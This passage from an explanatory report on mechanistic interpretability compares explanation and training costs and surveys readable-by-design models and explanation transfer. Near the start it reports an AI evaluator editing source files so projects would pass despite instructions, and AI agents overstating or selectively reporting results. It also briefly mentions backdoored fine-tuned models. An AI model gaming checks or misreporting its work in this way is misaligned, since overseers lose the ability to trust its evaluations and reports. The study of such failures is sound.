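Over 90% of the projects failed at least one check on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one on coherence, which covers the match between plan, results and conclusions. These figures sound worse than they are. One failed check was enough, the AI evaluator ran three times and any failure counted, and the checklist included minor faults such as repeated code. Some individual faults were serious, though:

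- An AI agent that repeated the study of sentences about two names wrote that its results "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Its circuit had a score of −4.2%, so on average it slightly preferred the wrong name.
- Another agent claimed to have found a circuit for recognising unanswerable questions. Ablating it did only 0.73 times as much damage as ablating random parts.
- A third reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. The full dataset gave 0.72.
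- A published human project on removing concepts from language models lacked the code for two of its experiments.

A reader could have found the problems in the first two reports by comparing their conclusions with their numbers. Finding the problem in the third required running the code, which reviewers of ordinary papers rarely have time to do. When Bai and colleagues stopped the AI evaluator from running code, or gave it only the written report, its agreement with the human experts fell from over 80% to about 45%.

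The experts found 87 faults. The AI evaluator found 67 of these, plus 51 others that were mostly in reproducibility. In one of the 20 it missed, an agent had measured an effect on only one part of the task but reported it as an average over the whole task. The comparison between people and AI is small, with only one expert judging each project, and all three experts co-wrote the study.

In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited the source files so that a project would pass, despite instructions not to. Bai and colleagues responded by restricting its access to files and tracking every change. They also found that it tended to pass projects when the checklist was ambiguous. An hour or two of expert review per project is still little time compared with the time it takes to find a mechanism, and it is best spent checking the main experiment and whether the conclusion follows from it.

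## Comparing the cost of explaining with the cost of training

An hour of expert checking costs about $125, if a researcher costs $250,000 a year and works 2,000 hours. In January 2026, training a language model as capable as GPT-2 cost about $73. So for small models, even checking a finished explanation can cost more than making the model. The *cost ratio* puts a number on this comparison:

cost ratio = (researcher hours × hourly wage + computing for the analysis) / cost of training the model once

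For example, 400 hours at $125 plus $1,000 of computing comes to $51,000. If the model cost $5,100 to train, the ratio is 10.

The comparison depends on whether the explanation is the first of its kind or a repeat with known methods. The first requires false starts, new tools and finding out what to look for, and a repeat can reuse all of that work. The same distinction applies to training, because developing a new design costs far more than retraining an existing one.

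### The estimate of 50,000

The best-known figure comes from a 2020 exchange of comments. In *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, Daniel Filan (2020) proposed that developers should understand an AI system's internal workings well enough to tell, before releasing it, whether it could cause human extinction. Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, replied that this would probably cost too much. He suggested that a system its developers understood might cost 100 times as much as one they did not, but later admitted that he had "pulled a number out of nowhere".

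He then made an estimate from real work, the study of one image classifier by Chris Olah's team. Training a classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost about $50. Shah guessed that people had spent around ten person-years on understanding the classifier, at $250,000 each:

(10 × $250,000) / $50 = 50,000

Shah listed several reasons why this figure might be too high and put rough numbers on three of them. Filan had already pointed out that later projects would benefit from lessons from the first. The last row of the next table shows the effect of Filan's point, assuming that a repeat project takes one person-year instead of ten.

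| Correction | Divide by | Ratio left |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 50,000 |
| Count the researchers who train the model | At most 2 | 25,000 |
| Count the runs spent on tuning the training settings | At most 2 | 12,500 |
| Count the cost of collecting data | Perhaps 10 | 1,250 |
| Reuse what the first project learned | 10 (supposed) | 125 |

The final figure is close to the 100 that Shah had made up, but that is a coincidence. He also considered using the price of a less efficient training run, which would be higher than $50. He decided against it because developers of expensive systems would already have made their training efficient.

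The first correction does not suit this classifier. Shah limited it to a factor of 2 because he expected computing to cost more than researchers in the large training runs of the future. But $50 pays for only 24 minutes of a researcher's time, and nobody designs an image classifier in 24 minutes. If the design took one person-year, the model cost about $250,000 to develop, and the ratio depends almost entirely on which prices someone compares:

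| | Developing the model ($250,000) | Retraining it ($50) |
|---|---|---|
| First explanation ($2.5 million) | 10 | 50,000 |
| Repeat explanation ($250,000) | 1 | 5,000 |

Shah's ratio of 50,000 compares the cost of a first explanation with the cost of retraining a model, which is the least favourable of the four combinations. It is the right comparison for someone who downloads a standard design, trains it cheaply and then wants to know how it works. A company dividing a research budget should compare the two first-time costs. Their ratio is 10, which is much less discouraging.

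The estimate may also be too low, because ten person-years did not produce a complete explanation. Shah thought the team was "maybe getting close" to one, but the team claimed much less.

### Five cases

The next table applies the formula to five cases from earlier sections. R marks a reported figure, E an estimate and C a calculation from the other figures. Published papers rarely state how many hours the work took, so most of the labour figures are guesses. In the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, for example, Neel Nanda describes working out the modular addition algorithm by "staring at the weights", which describes the kind of work but not how many hours it took.

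| Case | Cost of explaining | Cost of training once | Ratio | What the money explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition network | $125,000 (E) | $1 (E) | 125,000 (C) | The answers to all 12,769 sums |
| Two-name circuit in GPT-2 small | $250,000 (E) | $73 (R) | 3,400 (C) | One choice between two names |
| Image classifier | $2.5 million (E) | $50 (E) | 50,000 (C) | Part of the classifier |
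| Gemma Scope dictionaries | $630,000 (E) | $1 million (C) | 0.6 (C) | Lists of features, most of them not yet studied |
| Frontier model, one year's work | $20 million (E) | $1 billion (E) | 0.02 (C) | A sample of features and prompts |

These are the assumptions behind the figures:

- **Modular addition:** six person-months of research, and 20 minutes of training on one graphics processor at $3 an hour.
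- **GPT-2 small:** one person-year of research. The $73 buys a model on a par with the largest GPT-2, which has about 13 times as many weights as GPT-2 small. A price for the small model alone would be lower and the ratio higher.
- **Gemma Scope:** two person-years, plus $130,000 for the computing at 2026 rental prices, without storage. The training cost covers the two Gemma 2 models whose every layer has dictionaries, and uses the common rule of six operations per weight per token of training text.
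- **Frontier model:** 40 researchers for a year and $10 million of computing, set against a round number for a very large training run.

The labour guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Even then, the first three ratios would stay above 1,000 and the last below 0.1, but the Gemma Scope ratio could be above or below 1.

Repeating an explanation costs much less than producing the first one. Someone with the published method might need a day to look for the same waves in a new modular addition network, which would cost $1,000 and lower the ratio from 125,000 to 1,000. For the two-name circuit, ACDC needs minutes of computing to find candidate heads, and a week of work to label and test them would cost $5,000, for a ratio of about 70. An AI agent might do the whole repeat for a few dollars, but Bai and colleagues' experts needed an hour on average to check such a replication, and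 that hour alone gives a ratio of 1.7.

These savings apply only if the new network uses the mechanism that the old method looks for. Wu and colleagues' explanation of group composition fitted about half of 100 networks with the same design and task. If a repeat costs $1,000 and works half the time, each success costs $2,000 on average, and the researcher still has to explain the other networks from scratch.

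### Why a GPT-2 circuit has become relatively more expensive

In 2019, OpenAI trained the largest GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, which cost about $43,000 at $8 per chip-hour. In January 2026, nanochat, an open-source program for training language models, produced a model with a slightly higher average score than GPT-2 on 22 tests. Training took about three hours on eight H100 processors and cost $73. The price had fallen almost 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year. By early February, further changes had cut the time to 2.76 hours, and using spare capacity sold at a discount could lower the price to about $20.

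A circuit study that cost $250,000 would have cost about 6 times as much as training the model at the 2019 price, and 3,400 times as much at the January 2026 price. The ratio rose because training became cheaper, not because the explanation got worse or more expensive.

Cheaper hardware accounts for only part of the fall. Shah (2020), in *[AN #93]: The Precipice we’re standing at* summarises Asya Bergal's analysis of graphics-processor prices up to 2019. In the category that fell fastest, a given amount of computing became ten times cheaper every five years. Seven more years at that rate would make training about 25 times cheaper, so better software, model designs and training data would have to account for the remaining factor of about 24. Shah adds that the fastest trends may partly reflect manufacturers converting hardware from one kind of arithmetic to another, so they may overstate the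 improvement in the technology.

The cost of training a model of fixed ability falls by a factor of 2.5 a year, but researchers' wages do not. The ratio of explaining cost to training cost will therefore keep rising unless the labour of explaining shrinks as fast as the cost of training. Automated labelling shows that some of this labour can shrink that fast, although a label is a much weaker explanation than a tested circuit. Labelling every neuron in GPT-2 XL would now cost less than $300, about four times the cost of training a comparable model.

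Also, the $73 buys a new model, not GPT-2 itself. The new model has similar test scores but a different design and different weights, so it may not contain the circuit from 2022.

Cheap training helps researchers explain networks, because they can train many of them to test an idea. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks for one comparison, and Cammarata retrained an image classifier to see how its neurons developed. No outside researcher could do either with a frontier model.

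### Why the ratio is low for frontier models

The frontier model in the table has a ratio of 0.02, compared with 125,000 for the modular addition network, yet researchers understand the small network far better. The frontier model's ratio is low because the model cost $1 billion to train. If the next model costs $10 billion and the same team does the same amount of work on it, the ratio falls to 0.002, even though the team has explained no more than before and probably a smaller share of the model.

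What people have spent on explaining a model differs from what they would have to spend to meet a stated standard. The first three rows of the table come close to the required cost for a limited question, such as how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. The frontier row gives only what has been spent. Templeton and colleagues estimate that finding every feature in Claude 3 Sonnet would cost much more than training the model, and that excludes the cost of explaining how the features work together.

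If each useful attribution graph takes twelve hours of work, explaining one prompt costs $1,500. A budget of $1 billion, equal to the full training cost, would cover about 670,000 prompts. A popular assistant receives more than that in a day, and each graph explains only part of what the model did on its prompt.

A ratio is therefore useful only alongside a statement of what the money bought. The prices of two offers can be compared only once it is clear that both cover the same job. Dividing the price by the training cost is useful later, for judging whether a developer could afford such work as a routine part of making models.

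In a discussion with Filan, Shah imagined a law that would make this affordability matter. It would forbid AI systems above a certain amount of computing unless their developers understood them mechanistically. Shah thought research could make such a law more acceptable by lowering the cost of compliance. Filan replied that small savings on an extremely high cost would achieve little unless they made the law more practical than the alternatives. On the figures above, a developer could easily pay for the work researchers now do on frontier models, but that work would not satisfy the law.

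### Does understanding get harder faster than training?

Shah's main objection concerned how the effort of understanding a network grows with its size, rather than the starting figure. He thought effort would probably grow faster than size, because people would struggle to find modules that made sense to them even where modules existed. In the best case, he argued, a network divides neatly into modules and effort grows in proportion to size. Developers could then keep the ratio the same by adding researchers as fast as they enlarged their models.

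Filan answered that training costs also grow faster than size. A network with twice as many weights takes about twice as much computing per training step, and it probably needs more steps. So if the effort needed to understand a network grew only in proportion to its size, it would shrink relative to the cost of training.

The comments went on to put a number on this, using research from that year on how a language model's loss depends on its size and training computing. Limited only by computing C, the loss fell in proportion to C^−0.05. Limited only by the number of weights N, it fell in proportion to N^−0.08. Setting the two equal gives:

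C^0.05 ∝ N^0.08, so C ∝ N^(0.08/0.05) = N^1.6

A network with ten times as many weights then costs about 40 times as much to train. DeepMind later found, in the work that produced Chinchilla, that the amount of training text should grow in proportion to the number of weights. This raises the exponent to 2, so the larger network costs 100 times as much. The next table shows how the cost ratio changes when a network becomes ten times larger.

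| Effort of understanding grows with | Effort | Ratio if training costs 40 times as much | Ratio if training costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of weights | 10 times | Falls to a quarter | Falls to a tenth |
| Its square | 100 times | Rises 2.5 times | Stays the same |
| Its cube | 1,000 times | Rises 25 times | Rises 10 times |

Shah accepted that the ratio might fall in this way, but doubted that it would.

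Some evidence now exists for the computing part of the work. Chinchilla has about 600 times as many weights as GPT-2 small. ACDC would have to test about 1,200 times as many connections in it, and each test would take about 600 times as much computing, for a total increase of roughly 730,000 times. By the two rules above, the computing needed for training would rise about 28,000 or 360,000 times, so the computing needed for ACDC grows faster. Edge attribution patching needs no more passes in the larger model, so its computing rises only about 600 times. With this better algorithm, the computing for this one step grows more slowly than the computing for training, but the results are somewhat less accurate.

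Human effort is harder to measure. To find its growth rate, researchers would have to explain networks of several sizes to the same standard and record their hours. ARC's work on its AlgZoo networks comes closest, since it applies the same standard to all of them. ARC fully understood a network with 10 weights but only partly understood one with 432, although all of these networks take almost no compute to train. This supports Shah's claim, but the larger networks also handle longer sequences, so the task got harder as the networks grew.

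Larger networks may sometimes be easier to understand, since Cammarata found more specific neurons in larger image classifiers. If that holds generally, larger networks would have more neurons to explain, but each might take less effort. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is looking for methods that avoid most of the human effort. ARC says that academics could each extend its way of estimating a network's behaviour to a type of network they know well, but that it still learns something important from every new type, so the work is not yet routine.

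Shah and Filan also disagreed about which tasks would be hardest to explain, and later results partly support both of them. Filan thought planning was more likely than image recognition to involve precise algorithms that people could write down. The Sokoban network fits this well, since it builds routes step by step. Shah expected systems that outperform people to be especially hard to explain, and cited a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The chess concepts that researchers extracted from AlphaZero fit this view, because a description in words was too vague to predict AlphaZero's moves.

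They also disagreed about inputs that people do not naturally perceive. Filan argued that specialists understand the data in their own fields, so they could start from the inputs and work forwards. Shah replied that AI systems overtake people sooner on material such as DNA than on photographs. Fragment length, the signal in the Alzheimer's study, already had a name and a test, and a signal without either would have taken much more work to explain.

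The evidence does not settle whether the cost of understanding grows faster than the cost of training, but it suggests that looking for a single growth rate is a mistake. The computing needed for some steps grows more slowly than training costs, labelling grows roughly with the number of neurons, and the human effort needed to work out an algorithm can rise steeply between networks with a few dozen weights and those with a few hundred. Anyone who commissions an explanation can help by asking for separate records of the hours spent building tools, finding the mechanism and checking it, because a single total does not show which of these a repeat would avoid.

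### The scale of organised efforts

In 2020, Filan said that nobody knew how hard this work was because few people seemed interested in trying it. Since then, investors have put far more money into it. Goodfire announced a $50 million funding round in April 2025 and a $150 million one in February 2026. At $250,000 per person-year, the two rounds would pay for 800 person-years, or 80 projects the size of the one in Shah's estimate. The real number would be lower, because a company also has to pay for computing, sales and product development.

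Government funding came earlier but mostly had a different aim. In 2017 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a four-year programme called Explainable AI, with about a dozen research teams. It sought explanations that would help users decide when to trust an AI system. Many of these explanations gave reasons for single decisions, so the programme's spending would be a poor guide to the cost of explaining a whole mechanism.

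Some critics doubt that more money would help. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that more than a decade of research has given little sign that detailed mechanistic explanations will work in practice, and that complex systems cannot easily be reduced to simple mechanisms. Nobody has refuted this argument for complete explanations of frontier models. It is weaker for narrow domains, where researchers have explained small networks and single behaviours for sums that a company or university department could afford.

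## Training a readable model instead

Even a company that can afford to explain a finished model may do better to train another one under constraints that make its steps understandable from the start. These *readable-by-design* models range from lists of three rules to language models with billions of weights. People can read all of the simplest ones but only parts of the larger ones.

### Rudin's case for simple models

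Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, such as those about parole, credit and medical treatment. She used "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the outputs of the original. A simpler model that always agreed with the original would make the original unnecessary, but one that agrees 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and users may not know which cases.

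An imitation can also give the same answers as the original model for different reasons. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to estimate how likely someone is to be arrested again. ProPublica fitted a model to COMPAS scores, found that its own model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

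This second objection matters less for a mechanistic explanation, because researchers test the explanation by changing the network's internal steps. The first objection still applies, since even the well-studied two-name circuit in GPT-2 small left 13% of the logit difference unexplained.

Rudin's best example is a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO required entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. She reports that interpretable models did just as well on these data. Her own team won a prize with an additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each factor, so a lender can see how each one affected an applicant's score.

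She also describes a program that found these rules for predicting an arrest within two years of release:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, the rules and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and wrong predictions. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain an error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. But this comparison is weaker evidence than the credit competition, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin says the documentation suggests that people could read COMPAS if the company published it.

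Simple models can be hard to build. The program behind the rules looks for the list with the lowest value of:

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, but the program found the best one in under a minute by ruling out large groups of lists at once. People find this kind of search difficult, and one of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a medical scoring system by hand. Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more expertise and computing, but argues that avoiding a flawed model is worth it when the stakes are high.

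Rudin suspects that a simple model can often do as well as a complicated one because limited data often leave many different models about equally accurate, and a large enough collection of them probably includes a simple one. An easy check is to train several very different kinds of model on the same data. If they get similar accuracy, a simple one is worth trying.

### Images and language

Rudin's argument works best for data in which each entry already means something, such as age or number of missed payments. A single pixel means very little, so a short list of rules about pixels would be useless. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning performs much better on images, but denies that it has to be a black box.

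Her alternative is a network that compares parts of a picture with *prototypes*, which are pieces of training images. To identify a bird, it might score how closely the head and throat resemble those of a clay-colored sparrow, then add up the scores. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from, though harder to train. But because the prototypes come at the end of an otherwise ordinary network, a user can see that the network rated two heads as similar but not how it measured the similarity.

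Readable models are even harder to build for language, because no short list of rules can continue an arbitrary text. Researchers have therefore kept the transformer and tried to make parts of it readable.

### Forcing most weights to zero

For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers with very few connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. When each neuron has so few connections, a concept can't easily be spread over many parts of the network.

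The models learned to write Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 small tasks with two possible answers each, such as choosing a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The circuits were on average about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance on the task.

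Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. One reason is that graphics processors are built to multiply full blocks of numbers. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks but only about 60 trillion on other work, so skipping scattered zeros saves little time. Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever approach the efficiency of ordinary ones. They have also had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models readable.

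### How a sparse model closes a string

Suppose the model has to complete the line `print("hello`. The string opened with a double quotation mark, so it has to close with one. The circuit works like this:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to opening quotation marks. The *quote detector* is positive for both kinds. The *quote-type* neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
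2. A later attention head uses the quote detector as its key, so the last token attends mainly to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the quote type to the last position. A positive value raises the score of a double mark, and a negative value raises the score of a single one.

Here is the calculation with invented numbers and a query of 1:

| | `print` | `("` | `hello` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote detector (key) | 0 | 5 | 0 |
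| Quote type (value) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Attention from the last token | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.7% |

The head outputs 0.987 × 2, or about 1.97, so the model produces a double mark. If the string had opened with a single mark, the quote type would be −2 and the output −1.97.

The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and Gao and colleagues could draw all of them in one diagram. Explaining it took roughly one researcher-day, or about $1,000 at $125 an hour. That is far less than the estimated person-year for the two-name circuit in GPT-2 small, but this circuit's task is simpler, and the researchers chose the three circuits they explained by hand because those circuits looked simple.

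Another circuit determines whether to close one list or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one open bracket in ten. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. This correct prediction about new inputs is good evidence for the explanation. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

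*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. But a single weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each.

### Linking a sparse model to an ordinary one

Training a readable model does not explain how the ordinary model that a company already uses works. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two with *bridges*, which translate activations between an ordinary model and a sparse one at each layer. They trained the sparse model and the bridges together so that a run could start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, with nearly the same output as the ordinary model would produce alone.

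To test the link, they changed the quote type in the sparse model from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model. This made the ordinary model much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

These results are preliminary and come from an ordinary model with only four layers. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model on one important domain, such as deception or refusals, which would need less computation than covering everything a large model does.

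### A language model with named concepts

A *concept bottleneck* makes a model express its input as named concepts before it answers. For example, a classifier for moles might first score a photograph for asymmetry, uneven colour and size, then calculate its answer from those scores. A doctor could spot a wrong score and correct it.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) adapted this idea for Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. They had another language model tag 44 million passages and grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts. An automatic labeller then marked these concepts in about 11 billion passages of training text.

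The *concept module* sits between the transformer and the final scores for each token. It divides the transformer's last activations into three parts:

activations = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Each concept has a learned direction and a strength between 0 and 1. The unnamed concepts have no labels, and training fits them to whatever the named ones leave out. Because the final step only multiplies and adds, every token's score divides in the same way. In this invented example, the model is scoring the word "oven":

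| Part | Strength | Effect at full strength | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baking (named) | 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Chemistry (named) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Unnamed concepts | | | 1.6 |
| Remainder | | | 0.5 |
| Total score | | | 5.0 |

Removing "baking" at this point would lower the score by exactly 2.4. Steerling's users can also strengthen or weaken a concept to change what the model writes.

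Guide Labs says in its release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), that users can also trace any output to the training data. Madsen and colleagues claim only that the system finds training passages that resemble the output, which does not establish that those passages caused it.

### What the concept module costs

To measure the loss in quality, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the module, using amounts of compute that varied roughly a thousandfold. They tested both ordinary models, which predict the next token, and models like Steerling, which fill in hidden tokens. They conclude that the module lowers quality by a small amount that stays constant as models scale up. One reason is that the list of concepts stays the same size, so the module's share of the weights falls from about 89% in a model with 10 million weights to about 4% in Steerling.

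The evidence for a fixed cost is limited because each curve for the best achievable loss was fitted to only four computing budgets. Loss also fell faster with added computing in the models that had the module. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the smallest models, which had too many concepts for their size and so performed unusually poorly.

They also used the small models to forecast Steerling's results:

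| Measure | Forecast | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss (lower is better) | 2.61 | 2.72 |
| Share of the output from named and unnamed concepts | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| Match between a concept's label and the words it promotes, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.77 |
| Overlap between named and unnamed concepts (lower is better) | 2.157 | 1.550 |

Steerling did slightly worse than forecast on the first three measures and better on the last. The difference in loss is equivalent to giving the right token roughly 10% less probability than expected.

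Steerling's average score on standard benchmarks was within about 10% of the averages for open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing. Those models also differ from Steerling in design and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the concept module's effect on the score. A customer who chooses Steerling over one of them still gets a lower average score, whatever the cause.

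Guide Labs, the start-up that built Steerling, has a commercial interest in these results. It raised $9 million from investors, according to *Guide Labs* (Chowdhry, 2025), and in June it launched a product based on the model. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) calls the product the first inherently interpretable AI platform. All the figures above come from the company, and no independent evaluation seems to have appeared.

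### Do readable parts make a readable whole?

Steerling's score of 0.876 could easily mislead a buyer because it counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones. In the "oven" example, named and unnamed concepts together contribute 4.5 of the 5.0 points (90%), but named concepts alone contribute only 2.9 (58%). A model could score close to 1 even if its named concepts contributed almost nothing. Buyers should ask for the share that comes from named concepts alone, measured on text from their own domain.

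The module does not block other information either. The remainder is whatever the concepts miss, so the three parts always add up to the original activations. Madsen and colleagues randomly drop some of the remainder during training to discourage the model from relying on it, but the finished model can still use it.

Labels can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its contribution to the score would be numerically correct, but the label would leave out part of the reason for the score. To reduce this risk, they sometimes replaced the model's own concept strengths with the correct labels during training. The label-quality rating of 3.77 out of 5 came from a language model. People rated the company's labels higher than labels written by other people (3.98 versus 3.50 out of 5), but that study tested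 whether a label fitted a list of typical words, not whether Steerling used the concept as labelled.

Even perfect labels would explain only the last step. They could show that "baking" raised the score of "oven", but not how the transformer identified baking as the topic. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand the whole model. A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its outputs. This objection is too strong for the final scores, because the named concepts are part of the sum. But it is a reasonable worry about the earlier layers, which may have determined the answer for other reasons.

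Sparse models have a similar problem, although people can examine every step. The main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts that the researchers left out of their simplified account have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think it would be difficult to trace this circuit without examples of the task. Reading 10 million weights at one per second would take about 1.4 working years, and the reader would still have to work out what the weights do together. Rudin's models are readable largely because people can keep three rules in mind at once.

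### When to explain, retrain or replace

Some models need none of this work. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the field grew up around low-stakes decisions such as recognising handwriting, where a single mistake matters little. For other models, these questions can guide the choice:

1. *Is the question about decisions an existing model has already made?* If so, explain that model. A new model cannot establish why the old one refused a loan.
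2. *Does each input already mean something, like a column in a credit file?* If so, try a simple model before paying for an explanation. Decide in advance how much accuracy you can give up, compare both models on new cases, and replace the old one if the loss is acceptable.
3. *Can you measure the useful signal without the network?* If so, as with DNA fragment length in the Alzheimer's study, explain the complex model once and use a simple one afterwards.
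4. *Would a smaller or somewhat weaker model do the job?* If so, consider retraining. A weight-sparse model suits questions about the exact steps of a simple task, and a concept-based model suits questions about which topics influenced an output.
5. *Is the answer to all of these no?* Then explain one narrow behaviour of the existing model, and state what the explanation leaves out.

Retraining a model to be sparse also raises its running costs. Suppose a small model costs $1,000 to train and $500 a month to run, and explaining one of its behaviours would cost $250,000. A sparse model that needs 100 times as much computing would cost $100,000 to train and $50,000 a month to run. Even if its circuit took only a day to explain, the higher running costs would cancel out the saving after about three months. A sparse model therefore makes more sense for research or occasional use than for a busy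 service.

Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A buyer can put the same requirement in a contract without waiting for a law.

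## Keeping explanations current as models change

A team that has explained a model, or trained a readable one, must recheck the explanation whenever the weights change. *Fine-tuning* changes them by continuing the training of an existing model on new examples, for instance to turn a *base model*, which only continues text, into a chat assistant. Changing the *seed* repeats the same training from a different random starting point. A new generation of a model usually differs in design, size and training data at once. Explanations hold up best after fine-tuning, and researchers know least about what carries over to a new generation.

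### What survives fine-tuning

Training a dictionary of features takes a lot of computing, so it would help if one dictionary worked for several versions of a model. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) tested whether dictionaries trained on base models also work on chat models. They replaced a chat model's middle-layer activations with the base dictionary's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. For Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model, the base dictionary did about as well as one trained on the chat model.

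The method failed on the first 2-billion-weight Gemma model, whose weights differed unusually much between the base and chat versions. Dictionaries also failed on a few unusually large activations, such as those at the marker that opens a text. These were less than 1% of activations, but the errors spread to the rest of the text, so the researchers had to filter out the large activations for much of their analysis.

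Anyone with an old dictionary can run the same test before training a new one. Suppose a chat model has a loss of 2.00, which rises to 2.10 with its own dictionary and 2.12 with the base model's. Retraining would gain very little, but it would be worthwhile if the base model's dictionary raised the loss to 2.60. A good result doesn't prove that every feature has kept its meaning, and the old dictionary may lack a feature for something the model learned in fine-tuning.

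Circuits can also survive fine-tuning. Prakash and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how Llama-7B tracks which object is in which box. They found that mostly the same circuit did this in the original model and in versions fine-tuned by other teams. The fine-tuned versions were better at the task mainly because existing parts of the circuit worked better.

Shone and Dunlap found something similar for neurons. They studied models that researchers had deliberately fine-tuned to misbehave, and compared each neuron with the same neuron in the base model. Some of the fine-tuned models had a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The fine-tuned models reused functions the neurons already had. If this holds more widely, a neuron's label should stay correct for longer than an account of when the model uses that neuron.

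They also studied *unlearning*, which is fine-tuning meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested on cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide it rather than remove it. An old explanation of how a model recalls a fact could therefore still be partly right after the model stops giving the answer.

### New seeds and larger models

Dictionaries are much less stable when the seed changes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries on one MLP in Llama 3 8B and changed only the dictionaries' seed. With about 131,000 entries, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds, leaving roughly 92,000 in each dictionary with no counterpart in the other. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* mentions that different teams' feature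 maps of the same model disagreed.

This makes it easy to overestimate how much an update has changed a model. Suppose a company trains a new dictionary after an update and finds that it shares 25% of its features with the old one. Changing the seed alone could have replaced 70% of the features, so the update may have changed the model much less than the 25% overlap suggests. To measure the update's effect, the company would have to train a second dictionary on the old model with a different seed and use the overlap between the two old dictionaries as its baseline.

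Moving a dictionary to a larger model requires a translation, because the two models have different numbers of activations. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used a simple one:

larger model's activations ≈ A × smaller model's activations + b

Researchers fit the matrix A and vector b by running both models on the same text. A feature with direction d in the smaller model then gets the direction Ad in the larger one. Starting from a transferred dictionary could halve the time needed to train the larger model's dictionary. Probes also transferred well, but features related to meaning transferred noticeably differently from those related to structure, so success with one kind is weak evidence about the other.

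In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights through training on 300 billion tokens. The attention heads that did a particular job sometimes changed during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same and could also recur in models of other sizes.

So it helps to record the roles in a circuit separately from the parts that fill them. "Some heads copy the name that appears only once" may still be true after an update, even if different heads now do the copying. Researchers can then look for the heads that now fill each role instead of starting again. But the study covered only simple tasks in one family of models, and the work on group composition showed that even networks of identical design sometimes learn different mechanisms.

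### Explaining only the difference

If a company already understands the old version of a model, it may only need to explain what changed. This is called *model diffing*. One tool for it is the *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder that takes the activations of two models as input. Each feature has a single strength but two directions, one for each model. If fine-tuning a base model into a chat model created a feature, that feature's direction should have a length of nearly zero in the base model but not in the chat model.

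Early crosscoders reported too many of these new features. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced the problem to the penalty used in training:

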